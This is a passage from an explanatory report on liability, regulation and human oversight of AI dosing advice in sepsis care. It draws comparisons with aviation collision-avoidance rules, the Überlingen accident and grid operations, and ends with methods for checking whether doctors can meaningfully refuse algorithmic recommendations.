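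A follow-up experiment, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, looked at the order of work. Nearly 300 mock jurors, split into two groups, judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75 per cent found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong answer. A doctor who names her own doses before she sees the software's might benefit in the same way, though the researchers did not test this. The study cannot predict real verdicts, and nobody knows whether a second reading would help if the AI had also missed the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

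These experiments measure first reactions to short scenarios. In a trial, experts testify about normal practice and jurors deliberate, and most claims never reach trial. The radiology scenarios also had a right answer that was known by the end. In a case about a sepsis dose, the jury would hear doctors disagree about the right answer, so the AI's differing recommendation might carry less weight, or more if jurors treat the AI as a neutral referee.

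### Proving that the dose caused the death

Even a clearly careless dose may not lead to compensation. In England the claimant must show on the balance of probabilities that the carelessness caused the harm. In a hypothetical case, 40 in 100 patients like this one die on the dose she gave, and 30 would have died on a better one. If everyone who survived the worse dose would also have survived the better one, the worse dose accounts for 10 of the 40 deaths. The chance that it caused this particular death is then 25 per cent, and the family needs more than 50. On these statistics alone, they would succeed only if the dose had more than doubled the risk.

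When deciding what caused an injury, courts consider the individual patient as well as averages. Some American states compensate for a lost chance of survival, but the House of Lords refused to do so in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), which concerned a late cancer diagnosis. Causation becomes harder to prove with each further step in treatment, because a defendant can argue that another dose or a nurse's adjustment was the real cause.

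Missing records can help the family. Berz argues that existing case law lets judges draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information under its control. If the hospital or the maker cannot say which version of the policy produced the eight o'clock dose, a judge may assume the answer would have hurt its case.

### The hospital

A hospital can be liable for its doctor's negligence or for its own. An employer is generally liable for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, so families in England usually claim against the NHS trust. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors. In those cases, the family may have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own and that the patient relied on this.

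The hospital's own duties fit an advisory system more closely. American courts already require hospitals to take reasonable care in choosing and supervising medical staff, and a family could argue that hospitals owe the same care in choosing and supervising software. The questions would then include whether anyone checked that the policy had worked on patients like these, and whether the hospital noticed when doctors kept rejecting its advice. There are no known reported decisions on such facts.

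The hospital also sets the conditions under which doctors check a system's output. In their 2025 editorial *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto imagine a clinic that installs an accurate system for detecting sepsis early. The clinic reduces its doctors to validating or flagging the output, and gives each of them more patients because reviewing is quicker than assessing. Most would soon accept whatever the system produced. Giorgetti and colleagues are concerned that the doctor would then be blamed for a workflow the clinic designed, a hospital's version of the liability sink. In a claim based on the hospital's own negligence, the court can examine that workflow.

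Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to protect doctors who use AI products as intended. The association wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be liable for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. If a doctor had to use the software, this would place liability on those who controlled that decision. The protection would be harder to apply to a doctor who had two minutes to check the dose and a visible reason to doubt it, because using a product "as intended" normally includes checking.

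### The maker in American law

Patients can sue a maker for failing to warn of a danger or for selling a defective product. Makers of prescription drugs or medical devices have a partial defence to the first claim, called the *learned intermediary doctrine*. It allows them to fulfil their duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the doctor, who is expected to pass on or act on what matters.

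For a dosing policy, much depends on what counts as an adequate warning. A notice that the doctor remains responsible for all decisions doesn't help her identify which doses to distrust. She could act on a warning that the software doesn't account for heart disease, or that the recommended fluid dose assumes a vasopressor at the next step. The doctrine covers only warnings, so it does not generally defeat a claim that the design itself was unsafe. Such a claim can still be difficult in the United States, because courts have often treated software as information or a service rather than a product.

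Contracts offer makers another defence. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case that reached the Alabama Supreme Court, about a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The ruling binds only Alabama's courts, and it concerned screening, not a series of doses. In an interview with Medical Economics (2026), Silverboard says that many vendor contracts require a doctor's sign-off and contain broad disclaimers.

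A case in Texas has reached an appeal court over access to documents. Acclarent makes TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, and added AI functions to it in 2021. Two patients allege that TruDi contributed to damaged arteries and strokes, which the company denies. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When medical AI reaches the court* reports that on 21 September 2026 the court rejected Acclarent's attempt to hide parts of some documents. The ruling does not address liability, but access to such documents lets families learn what a maker knew about its system and how it tested it.

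### European product liability from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes several of these defences. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker's liability is strict, so the family must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One bad outcome would not prove a defect, since patients with septic shock die even with good treatment. The case would be much stronger if a policy repeatedly left very low blood pressure almost untreated.

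The family's case also becomes easier to prove. Once they have made a plausible claim, the court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the maker refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the maker must then rebut it. This could help with an opaque policy, though likelihood may still be hard to show when the death has several possible causes.

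Two of the directive's provisions matter when a doctor has final authority. The maker cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, so a licence like the one in Alabama would not defeat the family's claim. It also cannot reduce what it owes them because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. If a defective policy recommends a dangerous dose and the doctor carelessly approves it, the maker still owes the family full compensation, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital.

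Makers keep some defences. In most countries, for example, they can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. A hospital that retrains the policy on its own patients, outside the original company's control, may have modified the product so substantially that the hospital takes on the manufacturer's liability.

The directive also requires courts to consider how a product can reasonably be expected to be used, and it is easy to foresee that doctors will follow some recommendations in a series and not others. A maker that tested its policy only on the assumption that doctors would follow every step might struggle to argue that skipping some steps was misuse.

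The EU dropped a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, so negligence claims against doctors and hospitals remain a matter for each country's law.

### What overseers must be able to do under the AI Act

Liability rules apply after someone has been hurt. The EU's AI Act tries to prevent harm by regulating *high-risk* systems. Sepsis dosing software would almost certainly count as high-risk, because it is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. Article 14 requires the maker to design such a system so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it can do five things.

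| Ability under Article 14 | In the sepsis case |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies | The doctor knows that the policy cannot recommend diuretics |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking | Training shows her plausible but wrong doses |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that the dose is the median of a band and assumes later steps |
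| Decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output | She can enter her own doses |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Staff can switch it off |

Article 26 covers the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the maker's instructions, make sure the input data it controls are relevant, and monitor the system. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the maker and the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for a hospital that may have to defend itself, because families have three years to bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive.

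Neither article specifies how many minutes a doctor needs per patient or how to check whether she understands the output. Giorgetti and colleagues point out that Article 14 gives little detail on how to make oversight effective, even though the role it creates may lead courts to hold the doctor more responsible. Article 26 partly offsets this, because a hospital that assigns the role without time or training has arguably failed to provide the necessary support.

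These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that an amending law postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who is entitled to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A maker of dosing software will therefore face the new product liability rules for about twenty months before Article 14 applies. After that, a dosing screen that made refusal impractical could breach Article 14 and count against its maker in court, because breaching a mandatory safety requirement creates a presumption of defect if the requirement was meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

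### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people, including patients, the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, come with safeguards such as the right to have a human intervene. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, observes that most clinical AI falls outside the article because a clinician formally makes the decision. Human review, which is meant to protect patients, may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation.

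In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice weakened that formal answer. A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her score. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA disclosed only its general method, claiming trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court had indicated that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would owe no explanation for a decision it had not made, and the lender could not explain a score without knowing how it worked.

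A dosing policy closely parallels SCHUFA. If doctors on a ward approve nearly every dose within seconds, a patient could argue that the software decides and the doctors only sign. The hospital would then have difficulty complying with the law, because Article 22 allows solely automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and a patient in septic shock can seldom consent. But SCHUFA concerned a score that one company sold to another, which then refused someone a contract, and the Court of Justice has not extended the ruling to treatment. A high acceptance rate is also ambiguous, since doctors should accept most of the advice from a good system. The hospital would need evidence that doctors check the advice, such as records of the doses they chose before seeing it and their reasons for refusing it.

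The AI Act may not give patients a right to an explanation either. Article 86 limits that right to uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage and public benefits but not drug dosing as such. Ankolekar presents the duty to explain more broadly, as applying to deployers of high-risk systems in general.

### FDA's test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a 2016 statute excludes decision-support software from that category if it meets four conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the FDA revised twice in January, explains how the agency interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring equipment. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement without directing it. It must also let the professional independently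 review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

FDA recommends meeting the last condition with a plain description of the intended use, the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including any missing readings. FDA does not accept that a professional can review advice meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision, because she is unlikely to have time. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and still has not defined "time-critical".

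The AI Clinician would probably fail three of the four conditions. It combines repeated readings of heart rate and blood pressure, and FDA treats analyzing hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as analyzing a pattern. It recommends one dose for each treatment, which FDA accepts when only one option is clinically appropriate, but that is hardly true of fluids in sepsis. It also supports time-critical decisions, because doctors give vasopressors when blood pressure is dangerously low. FDA already classes sepsis alarm software as a device, partly for that reason.

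By contrast, the agency accepts that a program meets the first three conditions if it reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several suitable intravenous fluids. A policy for linked steps might meet them too if it advised on a slower disease, such as diabetes with drugs reviewed every three months, took single laboratory results as inputs and offered a ranked list of options.

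The independent review would still be harder than for a one-off recommendation, because the policy's ranking is based partly on the later treatment it assumes. FDA's recommendations do not mention such assumptions, but FDA does ask that the professional be able to see how the logic applied to her patient. A list that left out the assumed treatment could hardly meet that request. The maker would have to state the planned next steps beside each option, or show how the ranking changes without them.

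Software that fails the test is still legal, but it is subject to FDA oversight as a medical device. Software that passes can reach hospitals without FDA examining its evidence, so the hospital has to examine more of it itself. A maker's route through FDA can also affect later lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review, blocks many claims under state law. The more common clearance for devices similar to existing ones gives makers much less protection.

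Europe and the United States attach opposite consequences to a similar idea. Under the AI Act, a high-risk product may not go on sale unless people can oversee it effectively, whereas the American statute treats a professional's ability to review the advice as a reason to leave the product outside device regulation.

### State laws that reserve a decision to a person

Some American states regulate who must make a decision as well as the software used. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor or another competent licensed professional may make that judgement, and the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The tool must also use the patient's own history and circumstances and may not base its result solely on data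 about a group. This would seriously restrict a policy that sorts people into 750 groups and treats everyone in a group alike.

Since September 2025, Texas law has let a practitioner use AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment from a patient's records if she stays within the scope of her licence, reviews the records the AI creates and tells the patient she is using it. Silverboard says that several states, by statute or through their medical boards, make the professional ultimately responsible for approving or denying AI recommendations.

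California's law takes the decision away from the software and gives it to a specified kind of person, much as aviation rules give it to the pilot in command. The Texas law mainly adds duties for someone who already had the power to decide. A Texas hospital could formally comply with a doctor who reviews each record in a few seconds, because the statute sets no minimum review time and no test of the doctor's understanding.

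## Choosing how binding the advice should be

Texas law requires a doctor to review the software's output but doesn't specify how readily she may reject it. Hospitals, airlines and grid companies mostly decide that for themselves. Their four main options range from information that leaves the decision open to automatic action that a person can only stop.

### Four degrees of force

| Degree | Time the person needs | Information she needs | Coordination | Who tends to answer |
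|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Enough to work out an action | A full picture of the case | She must tell others what she will do | She does, and the supplier answers for wrong information |
| A recommendation she may ignore | Enough to compare it with her own view | Facts of her own, and evidence about the advice | Others must find out what she chose | Formally she does |
| To be followed unless there is a stated reason | Enough to recognise an exception | The exceptions and how to spot them | Others can plan on her compliance | The rule's authors if she complies, and she if she departs without good reason |
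| Automatic action she can stop | Enough to notice an error and stop it | A clear sign of what the machine is doing | Machines can coordinate without her | The maker and the organisation using it, and she if she could have stopped it |

People are most exposed to blame when they may ignore a recommendation, because others can blame them whether or not they follow it. Under a "follow unless" rule, people who complied can cite the rule in their defence, but they are still responsible for missing an exception they should have recognised.

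Aviation authorities list in advance the acceptable reasons for overriding a recommendation, because a pilot has no time to write one down. A hospital can let doctors give their own reasons, which allows them to act on facts nobody foresaw but also allows poor judgement.

If a system acts automatically, people don't have final authority in the strict sense, and the power to stop it may be of little use. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software relying on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Both crews had switches that could cut off the software, but neither regained control in time.

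### Collision warnings in the cockpit

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), the main type of what international rules call an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). It uses signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft to estimate when they will be closest, and gives two kinds of warning. A *traffic advisory* prompts the crew to look for another aircraft, but they may not manoeuvre because of it alone. A *resolution advisory* is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, and the pilot should start to respond within five seconds. If both aircraft need resolution advisories, their TCAS units coordinate to give opposite directions, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

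American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. But the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets common procedures, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory. According to OPSGROUP, a site for flight crews, the exception is when following it would put the aircraft in greater danger, such as from terrain or a stall. The Swiss aviation office (BAZL) says in *Resolution advisories* (2025) that pilots must obey at once, even if air traffic control has told them something else.

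The two rules are compatible because the pilot may still refuse, but only for a good reason. Under a 2001 circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a crew that does not respond is in effect taking responsibility for keeping the flight safe.

This strictness is justified because the crew has only seconds, too few to question the advice or consult a controller, and because the other aircraft's advisory depends on this crew complying. A pilot who goes the opposite way may fly into the space where TCAS has just sent the other aircraft.

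### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Pilots did not always have such a clear rule. Shortly before midnight, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots aboard was flying north over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. A Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard was flying west at the same height. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague had gone to rest, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict alert from his screen and cut the main telephone lines. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation, on another radio frequency.

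The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly by 1,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down. TCAS tells it to climb and tells the Boeing to descend, which the Boeing's captain does |
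| 33 | A copilot with no official duties on the Tupolev points out the climb advisory. The pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then reports the other aircraft on the right, when it is on the left |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent. The controller, occupied with the Airbus, does not hear |
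| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot points this out too |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

A later simulation showed that the first pair of TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. BFU also found that the controller's late instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

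The Tupolev's pilots could not have resolved the conflict by eye, because it was dark and the aircraft were closing at more than 360 metres a second. The navigator thought the Boeing would pass beneath them.

The written rules were contradictory. One ICAO document left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict, while another said they must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory. The Tupolev's manual also prohibited such manoeuvres, but treated air traffic control as the main protection against collision. BFU counted these contradictions among the causes. It accepted in principle that the pilot should make the final decision, but argued that a pilot has no better basis for that decision than TCAS provides.

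In October 2002 the investigators recommended that pilots follow resolution advisories regardless of any contrary instruction from a controller, and ICAO later revised its procedures accordingly. The software also needed correcting. TCAS could already reverse an advisory, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two stayed at nearly the same altitude as they descended. According to an analysis by Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, a modification developed before the accident would have produced a reversal in time to prevent it if the Boeing's crew had complied.

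Under ICAO's rules, the controller also stopped being responsible for keeping the affected aircraft apart once a pilot left the assigned path to follow an advisory, and became responsible again after acknowledging that the pilot had returned. This division was clear, but it relied on a radio report that the Zurich controller never heard. BFU therefore recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically. The investigators did not assign blame, but in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company of negligent homicide.

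### A policy that allows for late pilots

Engineers wrote the TCAS logic as a long set of rules and assumed a standard pilot who reacts after five seconds. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a policy that a computer calculated from a *Markov decision process*, the same framework of states, actions and rewards that the AI Clinician uses.

The state consists mainly of the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are close horizontally, and the current advisory, including whether the pilot has started to respond. The actions are the possible advisories, including none. The rewards are penalties, with a very large one for a near collision, a small one for each alert, and further small ones for strengthening or reversing an advisory. The designers also set probabilities for how the aircraft will move over the next second and whether a pilot who has not yet responded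 will start to. The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach and stores the expected total penalty for each advisory in a table. In flight, the unit averages those values over the states that fit its imperfect measurements, then chooses the advisory with the lowest average.

The assumption about pilots can change the advice. In an invented example, two aircraft will be closest in 25 seconds. A manoeuvre needs 10 seconds to separate them, so the pilot must start within 15. There is a 10 per cent chance that their paths conflict, and five more seconds of tracking would show whether they do. The penalty is 1 for an alert and 1,000 for a collision.

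- If every pilot starts exactly five seconds after an alert, either choice prevents the collision. Alerting now costs 1. Waiting costs 0.1 on average, because only one case in ten turns out to need an alert.
- If a pilot has a one-in-six chance of starting in each second, the average delay is still five seconds. But 6.5 per cent of pilots have not started after 15 seconds, and 16.2 per cent have not started after 10. Alerting now costs 1 + 0.1 × 65 = 7.5, and waiting costs 0.1 × (1 + 162) = 16.3.

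The system should therefore alert an unpredictable pilot immediately and wait longer before alerting a punctual one. By contrast, the AI Clinician's values are calculated as if doctors will follow every later recommendation. Even so, a model of pilots' responses that includes only late and absent ones leaves out pilots who go the wrong way.

### How often pilots comply

Pilots go the wrong way more often than the strict rule suggests. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) used a year of radar data, covering more than nine million flight hours, from the busiest European airspace. They classified the responses to first advisories as follows.

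| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 18% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% |

The figures for 12 seconds cover only advisories that lasted that long. Radar also registers an advisory up to three seconds late and can misjudge vertical speed. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) removed duplicates in a revised study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, and added a second scoring method that credited pilots who were changing vertical speed as fast as the standard response allows, even if they had not yet reached the required rate. Across 1,176 advisories, compliance still varied with the type of advisory and the scoring method, and in the worst cases pilots complied correctly only a third of the time.

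Measured compliance is higher under other definitions. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68 per cent of test runs.

Compliance seems to matter for safety. In 2020 the Eurocontrol researchers could not say whether poor responses had reduced safety, but their revised study found that aircraft passed further apart vertically when pilots followed the advisory correctly. They did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Limited training may be one reason, since *TCAS RA Survey* reports that pilots practise the rarer advisories, such as climbing through the other aircraft's height, only about 30 per cent of the time.

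Some crews never receive the binding advice. In two weeks of data covering 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 operating with traffic advisories only, probably because most of those crews had selected the wrong mode. The display still shows nearby aircraft, so a crew may not notice that TCAS can no longer issue instructions to climb or descend.

One response is to let the aircraft fly the manoeuvre. Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow advisories, using either the autopilot or guidance on the pilot's display. 50 Sky Shades, an aviation news site, reports that the company introduced automatic responses on the A380 and A350 partly because it feared that pilots would react slowly or wrongly. In the experiment by Pritchett and Fleming, automation increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's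 altitude. An airline that judged the function by its average result could miss a failure in a rare and demanding case.

### Where the advisories stop

TCAS does not issue resolution advisories below roughly 1,000 feet above the ground, where an instruction to descend could cause a crash and ordinary airport traffic could set off many unnecessary alerts. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided below that limit near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the jet's TCAS worked as designed, but that the altitude limit prevented it from instructing the crew to avoid the helicopter.

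NTSB's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which the helicopter was equipped with ACAS Xr, the version of ACAS X for rotorcraft, which is still in development. The risk of a near collision fell by more than half without any change to the jet's altitude limits. Niles reports in *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* that ACAS Xr would have given the airline crew about eight seconds to react, instead of the roughly one second they had. The standard reaction takes five seconds, which would leave three for the manoeuvre, so a pilot who stopped to weigh the advice would lose most of the benefit.

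*Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), published by the pilots' union ALPA, reports that the investigators want new and existing aircraft to move to ACAS X. FlightGlobal's *Collision inquiry seeks lower altitude threshold for inhibiting alerts* reports that they also asked the FAA to evaluate lowering the altitude below which future systems inhibit alerts. The NTSB judged that a bill in Congress fell short, partly because it required only a study of whether lower limits were feasible. Lower limits would protect more flights, but they would also bring binding advice into airspace where a wrong instruction leaves little room to recover. Until the limits change, crews need to know that the absence of a TCAS alert near the ground does not mean there is no conflicting traffic.

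### Minutes on the grid, hours on the ward

Grid operators usually have minutes to decide what to do. They try to ensure that the network could survive the sudden loss of any one line or power station. Software checks every few minutes what each such loss would do, and can recommend a remedy such as switching a line or moving generation elsewhere. If the flow of power exceeds a limit that protects against a spreading blackout, North American standards allow at most 30 minutes to correct it. In that time an operator can simulate the recommended action, telephone a neighbouring control room and choose something else, so she can reasonably treat the software's advice as optional.

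The same standards are stricter about instructions between people. A regional coordinator oversees several companies' networks, and the companies must carry out its operating instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. A company that cannot comply must tell the coordinator. As in the cockpit, others plan on the assumption that instructions will be followed. Automatic relays handle faults that spread in a fraction of a second, disconnecting equipment before anyone could intervene.

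Extra time helps people only if they know what is happening. On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed in an Ohio control room, and operators worked for more than an hour without knowing it had failed. The US–Canadian inquiry found that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the blackout that followed, which affected about 50 million people.

A learned policy could also warn operators when they need to take over. RTE, the French grid company, has run competitions for programs that control a simulated network in five-minute steps. In 2021 it rewarded programs for alerting a human operator before they failed, but limited how often they could send alerts.

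In intensive care, the AI Clinician's recommendations come every four hours. Before accepting one, a doctor can examine the patient, repeat a suspect blood test or ask a colleague. She may have less time if the patient's blood pressure falls suddenly, but even then no one else is acting at the same moment on the assumption that she will comply. Nurses and the next doctor need to know what she chose, but they can read it in the patient's record.

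### When "follow unless" is safer

The value of discretion depends on how well a person can tell bad advice from good. Suppose the advice is right in 98 per cent of cases, every mistake does equal harm, and a person who rejects wrong advice always finds the right action. Letting her refuse improves the results only if she is more than 49 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one (98 ÷ 2). If the advice is right in 80 per cent of cases, the threshold falls to four times. Most people with a few seconds to decide cannot meet the first threshold, but a doctor who can see that a patient is overloaded with fluid might meet the second.

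"Follow unless" is therefore safer when the advice has a strong record in the conditions where people will use it, and the person knows little of relevance that the system doesn't. The case is stronger when checking would use up the time needed to act, or when someone else is relying on the person to comply. The exceptions must be few and easy to recognise under pressure. A pilot can respond to a stall or terrain warning within seconds, but an exception for "unusual traffic" would lead crews to argue as the Tupolev's crew did.

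The need to coordinate two aircraft supports the rule less often than the Überlingen collision suggests. Both aircraft received advisories in only 172 of the 1,084 encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski examined. In the rest, the pilot's response did not have to be coordinated with a second advisory, though the other crew might still have been following a controller's instruction.

Unnecessary advice also makes a strict rule harder to sustain. About two-thirds of the advisories in the 2020 study were instructions to level off. As Drozdowski and Michalski explain, TCAS may issue this instruction when two aircraft are climbing and descending quickly towards heights that a controller has correctly set 1,000 feet apart. The pilots may already intend to level off in time, so the alert can look like a false alarm. Airbus has a separate function to reduce the number of advisories in congested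 airspace, which may improve compliance more than repeating the rule.

Partial adoption can be worse than having no advice. The Boeing's crew did what today's rule requires and died because the other crew did not. An organisation that makes advice binding has to do so at the same time for everyone whose actions depend on it, and then check that they comply.

Sepsis dosing does not meet most of the conditions for "follow unless". The AI Clinician was built and tested on past records, the doctor often has information that the software lacks, and she usually has time to look. Its doses should remain recommendations that she may ignore. For a few hazards that doctors agree on, such as leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated, a hospital could require the doctor to act on a warning unless she states a reason not to, but she would still choose the exact dose.

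## Checking that the person can really say no

A hospital that treats an algorithm's sepsis doses as recommendations relies on the doctor to refuse the bad ones. A protocol can easily give her the right to refuse, but to use it while other patients are waiting, she needs time to decide, information that the algorithm lacks, enough competence to form her own view, another treatment that she can give, and no undue penalty for refusing. The EU's AI Act requires some of this in general terms, but each hospital has to check that these conditions hold on its own wards.

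### Five conditions and the signs of failure

| Condition | Check before use | Sign of failure in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time the whole decision during a busy hour | Most decisions take seconds, and refusals drop when the ward is full |
| Information the algorithm lacks | List what the doctor can see and the software can't, such as swelling | Her reasons for refusing only repeat readings the software already had |
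| Competence | Give her cases with a known answer and no advice | She refuses good and bad advice about equally often |
| A workable alternative | Have her order a different dose and see how long it takes to reach the patient | After a refusal, treatment is late, or the patient gets the recommended dose anyway |
| No undue penalty | Compare the forms and reviews that follow a refusal with those that follow acceptance | She writes down one dose, sees the advice and nearly always switches |

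The doctor needs all five. An experienced doctor with ten minutes to spare still can't refuse if the pharmacy has prepared only the recommended dose.

The signs in the last column are reasons to investigate, because each can have an innocent explanation. A doctor who examined the patient ten minutes before the advice arrived may need only a few seconds to judge it, so the hospital should time her from the start of her assessment. If she accepts nearly all the advice, that is easier to interpret when the hospital knows what she would have done without it. Suppose the doses she writes down first match the software's in 68 of 100 cases, and her final doses match in 99. She has then switched to the software's dose in 31 of 32 disagreements, which is hard to explain if she has useful information of her own.

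Another way to find out is to show the advice in a randomly chosen set of cases and withhold it in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial that did this with judges. The researchers believed it was the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. Earlier debate had focused mostly on whether the scores were accurate and fair, and much less on how judges used them.

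### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias leads people to accept advice they could have recognised as wrong. It can also make them miss a problem because no alert appeared. The opposite fault is rejecting good advice without a good reason. Researchers often call a general reluctance to use advice from algorithms *algorithm aversion*.

One person can have both faults, and an acceptance rate is not enough to detect either. In a hypothetical example, two doctors each receive 200 recommendations, 160 right and 40 wrong, and each accepts 180. Assume that a doctor who refuses wrong advice always finds the right dose.

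| | Right advice refused | Wrong advice refused | Right doses in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 8 of 160 | 12 of 40 | 164 |
| Second doctor | 16 of 160 | 4 of 40 | 148 |

A doctor who always followed the software would give 160 right doses. The first doctor does better than that and the second does worse, although both accept 90 per cent of the advice. The second doctor refuses good and bad advice at the same rate, so telling her to trust the software more, or to trust it less, would not solve her problem.

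Many people in experiments resemble the second doctor. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that measured people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. The assisted people did best in only 16 of them. A later meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in tasks where people made decisions.

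### Negotiating with advice about doses

Clinicians often neither fully accept nor fully refuse a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023) gave 24 intensive care clinicians treatment recommendations for real sepsis cases. Some ignored the advice and some trusted it, but clinicians also often followed one part, rejected another and put off a third, which the researchers called negotiation. Explanations generally raised their confidence in the AI. Sepsis treatment is a series of linked decisions, but the study examined clinicians' reactions to the advice and did not track how their choices affected later steps.

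*Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* (Sumner, Motani and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot in Singapore that did follow linked decisions. It tested CURATE.AI, software that fits a curve to a patient's own responses to different doses of a drug and uses the curve to recommend the next dose. The patients were outpatients with high blood pressure or type 2 diabetes. Doctors received a recommendation at each monthly visit, for up to four visits, and the researchers recorded whether they agreed. Each dose affected the readings available for the next recommendation.

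The researchers hoped for 40 patients and recruited 18, of whom only three reached the advice stage. The software produced usable advice for two of them. A 30-year-old man with high blood pressure received 7.5 mg of amlodipine at all four visits, as recommended. For a 62-year-old woman with diabetes, the software suggested 36 to 38 units of insulin each time. Her doctor prescribed 34 units at the first three visits and 38 at the fourth.

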